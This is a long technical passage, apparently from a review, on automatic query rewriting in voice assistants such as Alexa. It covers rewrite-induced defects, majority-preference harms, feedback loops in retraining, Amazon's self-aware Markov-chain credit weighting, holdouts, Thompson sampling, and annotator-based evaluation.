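Krahmer and colleagues compared two ways of checking an assumption. An *explicit* question, such as "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?", takes an extra turn. An *implicit* question includes the assumption in the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?", and needs no extra turn if the assumption is right. When the assumption was wrong, users' replies averaged 7.1 words after implicit questions and 3.4 after explicit ones, and 10.3% of users' turns contained no words, compared with 2.6% after explicit questions. They suggest starting with implicit questions and switching to explicit ones at the first sign of trouble.

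A music assistant that plays a song at once has no follow-up question where it could state its assumption, but it can announce the change: "I couldn't find Carter Five, so here's Carter Four." *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) describes a similar approach for people who rearrange a mixed-reality display by voice. If the system's confidence is above 80%, it makes the change, reports in speech and text what it understood, and lets the user undo it. If confidence is lower or there are several possible meanings, it asks first. By the formula, an 80% threshold is right when a mistake is five times as bad as a question. An easy undo makes mistakes less harmful and so justifies fewer questions.

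The timing and wording of a question also matter. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tells its shopping agent that a refused purchase uses up twice as much of the shopper's patience as a question, and that questions are most valuable before a purchase. These penalties are part of the benchmark's design, not measurements of real shoppers. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that people using a search engine responded much more to specific questions, such as "Who are you shopping for?", than to ones that would fit almost any query. This favours "Did you mean Carter Four?" over a vague request to try again, although people typing a search don't have to wait for a voice to finish speaking.

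A team that judges its assistant by the rephrase rate has a reason not to let it announce rewrites or ask about them first. Suppose 66 of 1,000 rewrites are wrong, and 75% of users who notice a mistake try again. If 40% notice a silent mistake, there will be about 20 rephrases. If the assistant announces each change and 95% notice, there will be about 47. The announcements make no rewrite worse and help more people get what they wanted, but they more than double the number of rephrases. Asking before acting also raises the count if the detector treats answers such as "No, Carter Five" as rephrases.

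### Hidden rewriting in image generation

An experiment on image generators measured the harm from silent rewriting without relying on users' reactions. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to reproduce a picture by writing text prompts for an image generator. They ran the experiment in December 2023 and analysed 1,893 people who each submitted at least ten prompts. They paid participants $4, plus an $8 bonus for those who scored in the top 20%.

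The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three OpenAI systems: DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged. In its usual form, DALL-E 3 passed each prompt to GPT-4, a language model, which rewrote it and typically added detail. Participants did not know that their prompts might be rewritten. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used a neural network to score how closely the images resembled the target.

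When GPT-4 was told not to rewrite prompts, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users, or about 0.19 standard deviations. With the usual rewriting, the advantage was only 0.0069, so hidden rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's benefit (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

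The true harm in this task may have been larger, because GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts it was told to leave alone, though by much less than usual. But the task was unfavourable to rewriting. GPT-4's additions could make an image more detailed or attractive, which helps someone with only a vague idea but not someone copying a particular picture. Jahani and colleagues therefore do not conclude that automatic rewriting is harmful in general. Their result is about one image generator from 2023, and unlike Alexa's system, GPT-4 was not learning its rewrites from users' retries.

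The experiment does show why the measure of success matters. Everyone had to submit at least ten prompts, so the researchers could not mistake a low number of retries for satisfaction, and they could judge results independently against the target image. They also found that, with rewriting suppressed, about half of the newer model's benefit came from people adapting their prompts to it. Silent rewriting can interfere with that learning because users see the result of words they did not write. A voice assistant's users face a similar problem when they change their wording and the system replaces it again.

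## Requests that worked until they were rewritten

As in the image-generation experiment, a silent rewrite can make a voice assistant fail at a request it would have handled correctly. This is a *rewrite-induced defect*. If the original request would have failed too, the rewrite is a *failed repair*.

| | Rewritten request succeeds | Rewritten request fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original would have succeeded | No harm | Rewrite-induced defect |
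| Original would have failed | Repair | Failed repair |

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give an example of a failed repair in *Graph Meets LLM*. A user wants "abcdefu", a song by Gayle, but the system receives "play abcdefg". A rewriter that follows most users might change this to the alphabet song. The user would get the wrong song, but "abcdefg" would not have produced the right one either. Developers can fix a failed repair by finding a better rewrite, but if the original request would have worked, the fix is to leave it alone.

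Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same request, because Alexa either rewrites it or doesn't. Suppose that a share *D₀* of requests fail without a rewrite and *D₁* fail with it. If the rewrite breaks a share *h* and repairs a share *g*, then

D₁ − D₀ = h − g

Comparing the failure rates before and after rewriting, D₀ and D₁, gives only the difference between harm and repair. The harm *h*, the share of all requests that worked until they were rewritten, is at least D₁ − D₀, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of D₁ and 1 − D₀. Ponnusamy and colleagues (2021) predicted friction of 78.5% for "play a. b. c." and 32.8% after a rewrite to "play the a. b. c. song". If friction matched defects exactly, the original would work 21.5% of the time, and the two rates would be the same whether the rewrite broke all of those working requests or none of them.

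### How a rewrite breaks a working request

The simplest cause is an unnecessary rewrite. In 2022, Ponnusamy and colleagues described a system that changes a successful request, "play la da dee", to "play lady". Users would then have to add the singer's name, Cody Simpson, to get the song. A rewriter that searches a large set of past requests can also confuse similar names. Chen and colleagues warn that "play songs by pink" may become a request for Pink Floyd.

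Chen and colleagues tested their rewriters on requests that had already succeeded, where the right decision is to do nothing. Amazon's existing personal rewriter, which searches each user's own history, changed 10.4% of these requests. A newer system with extra checks changed 2.1%. Some of these changes would have been harmless, because the new wording may also work. But even a low rate matters when most requests succeed. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests work, and 50 of the 200 failures have a correct replacement in the user's history. At the measured rates, the older system would repair about 33 requests and alter 83 working ones, while the newer system would repair 35 and alter 17.

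An assistant can reduce this risk by rewriting a request only when it is unsure of the original. *Personalized Search-based Query Rewrite System for Conversational AI* (Cho, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) says that assistants often use the rewriter when speech recognition or language understanding has low confidence. This protects unusual titles less, because they may get a low confidence score even when the assistant has heard them correctly.

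A rewrite can also drop a detail that mattered. One rewrite that Ponnusamy and colleagues examined in 2021 turned "play happier by d. j. marshmello" into "play happier". Several artists have songs with that title, so the shorter request can easily produce the wrong one. Predicted friction rose from 30.9% (standard error 9.43 percentage points) to 60.5% (standard error 8.14). If the two estimates are independent, the increase of 29.6 points has a standard error of about 12.5 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 54 points. The rewrite very probably does harm, but how much is uncertain.

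These rates are also predictions rather than counts of what happened to users. The models that produced them use features such as the domain, the intent and the named items. Given one interaction with friction and one without, the models correctly identified the one with friction only 66% of the time for requests in general and 62% for rewrites.

Dropping the artist's name can help in other cases. "Play walk hard by dewey cox", which names a fictional singer from a film comedy, led to friction in six of eight uses, compared with eight of 24 for "play walk hard". These 32 uses are weak evidence, but they suggest that a ban on removing details would also block useful rewrites.

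Other rewrites work at first but become outdated, as the Carter rewrite did when the newer album became available. A change to Alexa's own software can also make a rewrite outdated, because the rewrite works around a fault and may stay in place after engineers fix the fault. For example, the system learned to turn "don't ever play that song again" into "thumbs down this song", which Alexa could understand. If Alexa later gained the ability to block a song completely, the rewrite would give people less than they asked for. Ponnusamy and colleagues say the components around the rewriter changed daily, which was one reason they searched for new rewrites every day.

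Popular rewrites can be especially slow to correct. Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that if a widely used rewrite suddenly goes bad, the Markov chain may need as much negative feedback as it had previously received positive feedback. Suppose a rewrite used equally often each day has succeeded 90% of the time and drops to 10% overnight, while the original request would succeed 60% of the time. A system that averages the last 90 days would keep choosing the rewrite for about 34 days. If it halved the weight of the data for every week of age, it would stop choosing it after about five days. Ponnusamy and colleagues propose giving recent data more weight, but in 2022 they had not yet done so and relied on separate checks that updated more often.

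The remaining cause is that users mean different things by the same words. Rewriting "turn on the moon light" to the "Moonlight Sonata" for everyone would break a working command for a user whose lamp is called "the moon". "Play imagine" is ambiguous even when Alexa transcribes it correctly. Fan and colleagues note that some users mean John Lennon's song and others want Ariana Grande's. The 2021 article includes the caveat that pooling users' behaviour can make things worse for people outside the "majority preference pool".

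### How an average can hide the harm

In this hypothetical example, a voice assistant rewrites a certain request for everyone who makes it. The rewrite fixes a common error for 90% of users, but for the other 10% it replaces a request that usually worked. All users make the request equally often, and friction matches defects exactly.

| | Friction without the rewrite | Friction with the rewrite | Change in defects per 1,000 requests from all users |
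|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90% of users) | 40% | 15% | −225 |
| Minority (10% of users) | 10% | 70% | +60 |
| Everyone | 37% | 20.5% | −165 |

A team that looked only at the average would keep the rewrite, and more data would make it more confident in that choice. The average alone can't rule out that the rewrite broke nothing. But friction in the minority rose sevenfold, from 10% to 70%, so the rewrite must have broken at least 60% of that group's requests.

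Removing the rewrite for everyone would return the average to 37%. Applying it only to the majority would lower the average to 14.5%, which would be better for both the average and the minority. If the minority instead stopped making the request, the average would fall to 15% and look almost as good.

To apply the rewrite selectively, the system has to identify which group a user belongs to. A lamp's name is in the user's device settings, but a preference for Ariana Grande over John Lennon may not appear anywhere until the user has asked for one of them several times.

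### How common bad rewrites were

In 2021, Ponnusamy and colleagues estimated that about 6.4% of the distinct rewrites in Alexa's traffic were bad, based on annotations of 921 chosen at random. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 8%. The estimate describes only Alexa as it was then.

Each distinct rewrite counts once, however often people trigger it, so bad rewrites' share of traffic can be much lower or higher than their share of distinct rewrites. Suppose that 64 of 1,000 rewrites are bad and that users trigger each good one 100 times a week. If they trigger each bad one ten times a week, bad rewrites make up 0.7% of rewritten requests. If they trigger each bad one 500 times, the share is 25%. Ponnusamy and colleagues say that weighting by traffic would inflate their numbers, but they give no weighted figures. Their remark follows several statistics, including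 some on how well Amazon removed bad rewrites, so it is unclear whether they mean that bad rewrites were more common in traffic.

The estimate also does not give the share of rewrites that broke working requests, because the article does not separate defects that rewriting caused from defects it failed to fix. It may miss harm to a minority of users as well, because an annotator who gives each pair a single label would probably approve the rewrite in the table above, which is right for nine users in ten.

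### Rewriting from a user's own history

Personal rewriting addresses the minority problem most directly, by drawing on requests that have worked for the same user before. *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan et al., 2020) tested the idea on Alexa's smart-home requests. In the paper's example, speech recognition hears "laundry room on" as "launch room on". The user has never successfully referred to a launch room, so the system proposes "laundry room on". Both versions go through language understanding, and another component chooses between them, whereas the lookup table simply discards the original.

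The researchers collected each user's successful requests over four weeks. From the following week, they took pairs in which a request failed and the user's next one succeeded. They then tested whether a model could predict the second request from the first, scoring it from 0 to 1 by its precision averaged over all levels of recall. A model without the user's history scored 0.225, and the best model with it scored 0.856. When the researchers set the best model's threshold so that 90% of its rewrites were correct, it found 42.0% of the possible repairs. The model without the history could not reach 90% precision at any threshold, because it could not tell whether a user was more likely to mean "bedroom" or "bathroom".

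Using a user's history can also cause errors. If a user has only ever said "turn on bedroom", a model that retrieves complete past requests may answer "turn off bedroom" by turning the light on. The best model avoided many such errors by taking "turn off" from the new request and the device name from the history. It was five times less likely to get the intent wrong.

However, every example in the test began with a failed request, so it measured only repairs, not whether the models broke requests that already worked. The later test by Chen and colleagues did measure this, and its result of 10.4% shows that a personal rewriter can often interfere when it should do nothing. This can happen when someone asks for something new that sounds like an old favourite.

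By 2021, Amazon had extended personal rewriting beyond the smart home. Cho and colleagues gave each user an index of up to 100 of their successful requests from the previous 30 days. For "play shooting the sheriff", a user's index might contain Eric Clapton's "I Shot the Sheriff", while a general index would also include Bob Marley's. The system still relied on data from other users. In the trained ranking model, 80% of the features describing defects across all users were among the 50 most important, compared with 40% of the features describing the user's own habits.

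Fan and colleagues reported that an earlier version, which added personal rewriting to their general search system, reduced the defect rate by a further 4% in live use. On test requests chosen because the correct wording was in the user's own history, the personal system offered a rewrite about 12 times as often as the general one.

### Too little data about each user

A personal index cannot help with a request the user has never made successfully. Chen and colleagues found that about half of all requests fell outside the user's recorded history, and that the defect rate for these was roughly 7% higher than for the rest. The users who most need protection from the majority's preference may also have the least data showing that their own preferences differ.

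Even for a repeated request, a few outcomes are weak evidence. If a rewrite has succeeded in four of five uses, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 38% to 96%. In their 2022 system, Ponnusamy and colleagues let a user's own results override everyone else's only when the 89% confidence intervals with and without the rewrite were both narrower than 0.588. Two successes without the rewrite and two failures with it would meet this loose standard. The system can therefore respond quickly to an unusual user, but a couple of accidental interruptions could also trigger the override. When the user's own data fall short, the system uses the results for all customers and so follows the majority's preference.

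As a compromise, Chen and colleagues borrowed rewrites from similar users. They built a graph linking users to the songs, videos and other items they had successfully requested. If two users had at least three items in common, one could receive rewrites from the other's history. Someone who said "play is it cake" and got an error could receive a rewrite from a fan of similar baking videos who had already reached the Netflix show *Is It Cake?*. New users with fewer than three recorded items would get no borrowed rewrites.

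With the larger pool of candidates, the rewriter initially changed 12.5% of the requests that had previously worked, up from 10.4% for the purely personal system. A larger retrieval model reduced this to 8.6%. Extra features, including how closely the names in the two requests matched and how often each name had led to a defect, reduced it to 2.1%. Among failed requests whose correct rewrite was missing from the user's own history, the system still offered a rewrite for only 5.0%, and 83.1% of those rewrites were correct.

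In a live A/B test, the system reduced the defect rate by 19%. This is the strongest result for personal rewriting among these studies, but like the earlier 4%, it is an average. Neither study reports whether requests from any group of users failed more often than before.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to guess what else a user might request. For a fan of musicals, it suggested *Guys and Dolls*, which let the system repair "could you gods dolls". With 200 candidates per user, fine-tuning the model for this task raised the index's coverage of new video requests to 24.5%, from 3.8% with the graph alone. These results were offline, and the guesses are evidence about people with similar tastes, not about what the user wants.

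Personal rewriting has since appeared in agents that operate apps through their screens. *PersonalAlign* (2026) describes a version in which a language model uses the user's past records to rewrite a vague instruction. The paper criticises this approach because it adds a step and personalises only the instruction, not the agent's individual actions. Limited user data remains a problem for newer systems. According to *CoPersona* (2026), standard methods for personalising language models assume that a user's own history is enough to model their behaviour, an assumption that is least likely to hold for a new user or someone with a new interest.

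## Learning from behaviour the rewrites have shaped

Once a rewrite goes live, the log records how people react to the result of the replacement instead of the result of their own words. Suppose a user says "play maj and dragons", the system changes this to "play imagine dragons", and the right band comes on. The session counts as a success because the user says nothing more. A training program that reads only the text from speech recognition will credit that success to "play maj and dragons", which has never worked on its own.

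Amazon's original Markov chain learned every day from the previous three months of logs, so its training data soon included the effects of its own rewrites. In 2022, Ponnusamy and colleagues described two resulting errors. If the program ignores rewrites, a request that fails on its own appears to work when a good rewrite fixes it. If it treats every rewrite as something the user said, a bad rewrite makes a working request appear to fail.

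### Predictions that change what they predict

Google engineers had already described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They call it a direct feedback loop when a model influences the data it will later learn from, as a rewriter does. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one program picks the products on a web page, another picks the reviews, and each changes what users click. Alexa's rewriter could be part of a hidden loop too, because Amazon also used rephrases to retrain language understanding. A rewrite that spares users from rephrasing removes those training examples.

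*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) points out that in such loops the source of the data comes to depend on the learner, which violates a basic assumption of standard machine learning methods. *Performative Prediction* (2020) examines when repeated retraining settles on a *stable* model, meaning one that fits the data it helps to produce, though such a model need not be the best one.

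The direction of the feedback matters. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, contrasts recommendations, which can fulfil themselves because people click on what a site ranks highly, with traffic forecasts, which can defeat themselves because drivers crowd onto the recommended route. In the simplest version of his model, each round of retraining gives

next estimate = s + b × current estimate

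where *s* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model and *b* is the strength of the feedback. Suppose a request fails 60% of the time without help, and the system intervenes more when it expects more failures, so that *b* is −0.5. Successive estimates of the failure rate are 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and they settle at 40%. With *b* at −1, they alternate between 60% and 0% forever. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when feedback is strong. But the settled value of 40% describes the request with the system's help. It would look the same as a request that fails 40% of the time with no help at all.

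The closest parallel to automatic rewriting comes from medicine. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, consider a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. If the score shows that a drug raises the risk, doctors take patients off it and admissions fall. A new score based on the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes will then underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updates can eventually leave the score alternating permanently between two values if doctors respond to it strongly enough.

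### Dropping a rewrite because it works

When training doesn't account for earlier rewrites, the system undoes its own corrections. It finds that a request fails and starts rewriting it. The request then appears in the log as successful, so the system stops rewriting it and the failures return. Ponnusamy and colleagues describe this oscillation, using the request "play theme" as an example.

A hypothetical example shows how long each phase can last. A request succeeds 30% of the time without a rewrite and 80% with one. The system averages the last 90 days of logs, credits every outcome to the original words, and drops the rewrite when the original appears to succeed 60% of the time. The same number of people make the request each day. After the rewrite has been live for *t* days, the original's apparent success rate is

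0.30 + 0.50 × t/90

which reaches 60% on day 54.

| Time since launch | Rewrite | Success rate for users | Apparent success rate of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Starts | 80% from now on | 30% |
| Day 27 | On | 80% | 45% |
| Day 54 | Stops | 30% from now on | 60% |
| Days 54 to 90 | Off | 30% | 60% |
| Just after day 90 | Starts again | 80% from now on | Just under 60% |

Users experience the old failure again from day 54 until about day 90, but the average doesn't change because each new day without the rewrite replaces a day from before the launch, and both have a 30% success rate. The successful days begin to leave the window only after day 90, which brings the average back under 60% and the rewrite back into use.

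The cycle then repeats about every 90 days, with the rewrite on for 54 days and off for 36. Over a full cycle, users succeed 60% of the time, which is exactly the switch-off point. If the system had kept the rewrite on, they would have succeeded 80% of the time.

This example overstates how well the system performs because it fixes the switch-off point. The Markov chain kept a rewrite only while its score beat the original's success rate, and the score came from users who reached the better wording by themselves. Users have no reason to rephrase a request that the system has already repaired. Suppose the rewrite starts with a score of 60% and nobody rephrases the request that way while the rewrite is live. The score then falls as the original's apparent success rate rises, and the two are equal after about 25 days. If the system keeps following this rule, the rewrite is on 27% of the time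 in the long run, and users succeed about 44% of the time.

Real traffic is noisier than this, so a rewrite near the boundary might switch on and off at irregular intervals. Someone reading the log could also mistake the pattern for a change in what users want, or for an intermittent fault in another component.

### Blaming the original for a bad rewrite

The obvious correction is to record the rewrite as a step in the session, which assigns credit correctly when the rewrite is good but is unsafe when it is bad. With a good rewrite, "play maj and dragons" leads to "play imagine dragons", which leads to success. Ponnusamy and colleagues show the problem with a bad one. In their earlier example, the system changes the working request "play la da dee" to "play lady", and users have to ask again. If the program treats the rewrite as the user's own step, the log appears to show that users tried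 one request, switched to another, and needed a third.

Once the system starts rewriting a request, every recorded step from the original leads to the rewrite, so the data can no longer show the original succeeding directly. The system's own rewrites then count as evidence that the original request is broken.

The chain's lack of memory can make the mistake worse. Suppose 100 people ask for "play la da dee", all get the wrong song because the request is rewritten to "play lady", and all succeed on the next attempt by adding the singer's name. Another 1,000 people ask for "play lady" because they want that song, and 950 of them are satisfied. The chain has 1,100 visits to "play lady", of which 950 end in success, so "play lady" scores 86% as a replacement for "play la da dee". The request with the singer's name scores 9%, and the original scores zero.

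The system would therefore keep a rewrite that every affected user had rejected. The chain does not distinguish users who said "play lady" from those whose requests the system rewrote to it, so the rejections are hidden by the successes of people who asked for the other song.

### Dividing the credit

The 2022 model, which Ponnusamy and colleagues call *self-aware*, avoids committing to either reading. Suppose the user makes request *i*, the system replaces it with *k*, and the user's next request is *j*. The model adds three weighted connections, or *edges*, to the chain:

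| Edge | Connects | Weight | Reading of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | *i* to *k* | α | The rewrite was a good replacement for the original |
| Succeeding | *k* to *j* | β | The user went on from the rewrite to the next request |
| Discounting | *i* to *j* | γ | The user went from the original to the next request, as if the rewrite had not happened |

The weight α is the probability that the request succeeds more often with the rewrite than without it. To calculate this, the model describes each of the two success rates with a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. If all values are equally plausible at the start, *S* successes and *F* failures give the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1). The curve narrows as observations accumulate.

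Let S₁ and F₁ be the successes and failures with the rewrite, and S₀ and F₀ those without it. Miller (2015), in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing*, derives several equivalent sums for the probability that one such rate exceeds another. One of them can be written as

α = 1 − Σ C(F₀ + i, i) × B(S₁ + 1 + i, F₀ + F₁ + 2) / B(S₁ + 1, F₁ + 1)

where the counter *i* runs from 0 to S₀, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*, and B(a, b) is (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. Suppose the rewrite has succeeded in eight of ten uses and the original in three of ten. The sum has four terms, which add up to 0.015, so α is 0.985. Ten uses of each are enough to make the rewrite very probably better, as long as the successes are real.

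The weight of the succeeding edge is

β = α^ρ

where the exponent ρ depends on how similar the requests are in text and in sound. Similarity helps because a follow-up that resembles an earlier request is more likely to be another attempt at the same goal. With α at 0.8, an exponent of 0.5 gives a β of 0.89, while an exponent of 2 gives 0.64. A larger exponent therefore weakens the link between the rewrite and what the user did next.

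The discounting edge gets whatever the route through the rewrite leaves over. That route consists of two edges, so its combined weight is αβ, and

γ = 1 − αβ

With ρ set to 1 for simplicity, the weights behave as follows:

| Successes with the rewrite | Successes without it | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.03 |
| No data | No data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1.00 |

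When the rewrite is clearly better, nearly all the weight goes through it, so a good rewrite no longer makes the original request look successful. When the rewrite is clearly worse, nearly all the weight goes straight from the original to the user's next request. "Play la da dee" then loses its strong link to "play lady", and the complaints are no longer hidden among the people who wanted "play lady". Without data, the model tends to discount the rewrite, because both steps of the route through it are uncertain.

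The two edges that leave the original have a combined weight of 1 + α(1 − β), which is usually more than 1, so the chain has to rescale the weights before using them as probabilities. When ρ is 1, a session with an uncertain rewrite can count for up to a quarter more than one with a settled rewrite.

The discounting edge cannot show how the original request would have performed without a rewrite. If a user says "play la da dee", hears the wrong song because of a bad rewrite and then adds the singer's name, the user still appears to have needed a second request. The model can remove the bad rewrite from the path, but evidence that the original request works has to come from sessions in which the system did not rewrite it.

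### How well the self-aware model worked

In tests against the earlier chain, the self-aware model increased the area under the precision-recall curve by 27.45%. Precision is the share of proposed rewrites that are right, and recall is the share of needed rewrites that a system finds. The area summarises both across different thresholds for rewriting.

Ponnusamy and colleagues also tracked the earlier chain's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and found that it was falling over time. This is the most direct sign in Amazon's publications that the loop did damage. Errors that feed into the next round of training should accumulate, whereas a fixed weakness would leave the system equally inaccurate each time. Changes in what users asked for could also lower the score, so the decline alone does not prove that the loop caused it.

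The team then ran live A/B tests for six weeks in 11 locales (combinations of language and region). Measured defects fell by 22.73% to 31.22%, depending on the language. Liu and colleagues later reported the same range for Amazon's graph-based rewriting, but for 15 locales across six languages.

These reductions are weaker evidence for the new weights than they may seem. Liu and colleagues say their experiments compared requests with and without rewrites. If the six-week tests used the same comparison, they show that rewriting reduced measured defects, but not how much of the reduction came from dividing the credit more carefully. The original chain had also cut measured defects by more than 30%. The main evidence for the self-aware model is therefore the precision-recall result and the decline of its predecessor.

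### Where the weights go wrong

Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that α is affected by errors in the defect model, which decides what counts as a success. Suppose the original request really succeeds 70% of the time, and when it fails the assistant apologises, which the defect model catches 60% of the time. The rewrite really succeeds only 60% of the time, but when it fails the assistant plays a plausible wrong song, which the model catches only 30% of the time. The original then appears to succeed 82% of the time and the rewrite 88%. After 200 uses of each, α would be about 0.95, and after 1,000 it would be above 0.999. More data pushes α further towards the worse option because the beta distributions account for uncertainty from small samples but not for uncertainty about the labels.

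Rare requests have the opposite problem, because α stays close to 0.5 for a long time. When successes and failures are evenly mixed, even the loose test for using a user's own results instead of everyone's requires about five turns with the rewrite and five without it. Few people make the same unusual request ten times in three months, and fewer still receive both versions of the response.

As with the original chain, a popular rewrite that turns bad is slow to undo. Suppose a rewrite has succeeded in 900 of 1,000 uses and the original in 60 of 100, and the rewrite then starts to fail every time. α drops to 0.5 only after about 500 failures. If the rewrite had succeeded in nine of ten uses and the original in six of ten, α would drop to 0.5 after about five. A popular rewrite may accumulate failures faster, but each failure gives a user the wrong result. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggested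 in their 2021 article that a check that removes a rewrite could report the removal to the chain as a failure, so that the chain would not depend on complaints alone.

### Evidence that disappears after launch

To calculate α, the system needs recent results from both the original and the rewritten version of a request. A lookup table that rewrites every exact match produces results only for the rewritten version. With a 90-day window, the last results from before the launch drop out after 90 days, and then nobody knows how the original would perform. Liley and colleagues make the same point about medical scores. Once every doctor receives the score, nobody can observe the outcomes that patients would have had without it.

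If the rewrite has succeeded in 80 of its last 100 uses and there are no results for the original, α is 81/102, or 0.79, whether the original now fails every time or works every time. The rewrite's success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it helps, because a rewrite that succeeds 80% of the time is an improvement on a request that works 30% of the time but a mistake for one that works 95% of the time.

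The Carter rewrite, for example, gave people who asked for Lil Wayne's newer album an older one. Ponnusamy and colleagues expected their friction check to remove the rewrite once the newer album became available, because requests for that album would start to succeed. But those successes can appear only when the system leaves a request unchanged or when users happen to choose a wording that is not in the lookup table. If all requests for the newer album led to the older one, the log would look the same after the newer album became available.

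In some settings, the missing figure can be calculated from successive models. In the earlier example with estimates of 60%, 30% and 45%, the second change is half the size of the first and in the opposite direction, so *b* must be −0.5. Adding half of the first estimate to the second then gives 60%, the failure rate without help. Hardt proves that three consecutive models are enough for this calculation, but the environment must stay the same from one round to the next. Alexa's other components changed daily, and a rewrite is either on or off for a given request, which does not fit a formula for gradual adjustments.

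The more dependable solution is to deliberately leave some requests unrewritten. Sculley and colleagues recommend either adding some randomness to a system's actions or keeping part of the data free of its influence, and Amazon's researchers have described both.

The system Liu and colleagues describe adds randomness with *Thompson sampling*. Its options are to keep the original request, use one of the possible rewrites, or ask the user a question. Each option has a beta distribution based on its past results. For every request, the system draws a random success rate from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and later updates that option's distribution with the defect model's output. With only the original and one rewrite to choose from, the system keeps the original with probability 1 − α. If the rewrite has succeeded eight times in ten and the original three times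 in ten, that is 1.5% of requests.

Thompson sampling keeps trying options that could still be the best and stops trying those that look clearly worse. Ponnusamy and colleagues sketch a similar scheme for "play a. b. c.", in which the system draws a random value from each option's predicted friction and picks the option with the lowest. The predicted friction is 78.5% for the original (standard error 1.26 percentage points), 32.8% for "play the a. b. c. song" (0.73) and 34.1% for "play the alphabet song" (6.27). The system would therefore pick the two rewrites about 58% and 42% of the time, respectively. It would practically never pick the original, whose predicted friction is more than 30 standard errors above that of "play the a. b. c. song". This is sensible as long as nothing changes, but if engineers repaired Alexa's handling of the original, the system would have almost no chance of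 detecting the repair, because the rewrites would work as well as before and it would keep choosing them.

A holdout avoids this by leaving a fixed share of requests unrewritten, even when the choice appears settled. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the system withheld 2% of the rewrites it would otherwise have made. Because it would have rewritten only about one request in 20, the holdout affected roughly one request in 1,000. A random holdout works like the control group in a clinical trial, as Liley and colleagues note, and it raises the same ethical problem, since people in it go without a benefit that others receive.

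Withholding a rewrite from a small share of requests often does little harm. In the example where a rewrite raises success from 30% to 80%, withholding it from 2% of requests causes one extra failure per 100 requests. The oscillation causes 20, even with the generous fixed switch-off point. The calculation would be different for requests such as emergency calls, where a single avoidable failure could be serious.

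A holdout restores much less evidence about rare requests. If users trigger a rewrite 1,000 times a week, a 2% holdout produces about 257 results for the original in 90 days, enough to estimate its success rate to within about six percentage points. The same holdout produces only two or three results for a rewrite triggered ten times a week. To learn about rare requests, a system has to withhold a larger share of their rewrites or pool results from similar requests, which brings back the risk of treating people who want different things as if they wanted the same thing.

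## Testing rewrites before release

A holdout produces evidence only after a rewrite has gone live. Before that, developers can ask people to judge the rewrite, estimate its effect from old logs, limit how much an update may change, or replay past requests that went wrong. These checks differ in whether they can detect unnoticed abandonment, a changed intent, a newly broken request or the feedback loop.

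### Asking people to judge rewrites

The annotators judged 5,679 distinct pairs and found 93.4% of the Markov chain's rewrites accurate, with a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way. Ponnusamy and colleagues also counted 12 improvements for each deterioration. Some of the accurate rewrites must therefore have made no difference to the user. If all 93.4% had been improvements, there would also have been about 7.8% deteriorations, for a total above 100%. If every inaccurate rewrite made things worse, about 79% of rewrites were improvements and 14% changed nothing.

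The neural network that the team had trained on rephrases was only 55.2% accurate on the same requests. Ponnusamy and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. The chain learned from everything users did over three months, not just from rephrases. It took account of how often users moved from one request to another, whereas each pair appeared only once in the network's training data. And it pooled different wordings that had the same interpretation. The test also favoured the chain because it used only requests for which the chain had found a rewrite. The network got no credit for the many other requests it could have rewritten.

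With annotation, unlike with a rephrase rate, a rewrite cannot pass merely because users gave up or failed to notice a mistake. But annotators lack "full visibility into user's goal and context", as Park, Yuan and colleagues point out. Their Alexa study allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. In 4,729 cases where users had answered yes or no to Alexa's feedback question, annotators agreed with them 97.4% of the time. Much of this agreement would occur by chance because most users were satisfied. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.79 out of 1. If annotators and users found the same share of responses unsatisfactory, the two figures imply that about 6.5% of users were dissatisfied and that annotators missed one in five of them. The sample left out users who had interrupted Alexa.

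The wording of a request often fits several goals. For *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, four annotators judged documents without knowing what the searcher wanted. For 18% of query-document pairs, one annotator gave the lowest score and another the highest. Developers can see from such disagreement that the labels are uncertain, but they get no warning when all the annotators misunderstand a request in the same way. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) points out that collecting more labels cannot fix a shared misunderstanding.

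A language model could judge far more rewrites than people can, but it doesn't know the user's goal either. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise chatbot answers with and without the user's feedback. They kept the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. A stronger model then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In real conversations, it preferred the corrected answer 34% of the time when a large model had written the revisions, and 54% when a small one had. The exact rates are uncertain, because the judge could also declare a tie and the automatic labels for "fixed" agreed only weakly with a human check. Still, a model judging rewrites would face the same difficulty whenever only the user's next words reveal what the user meant.

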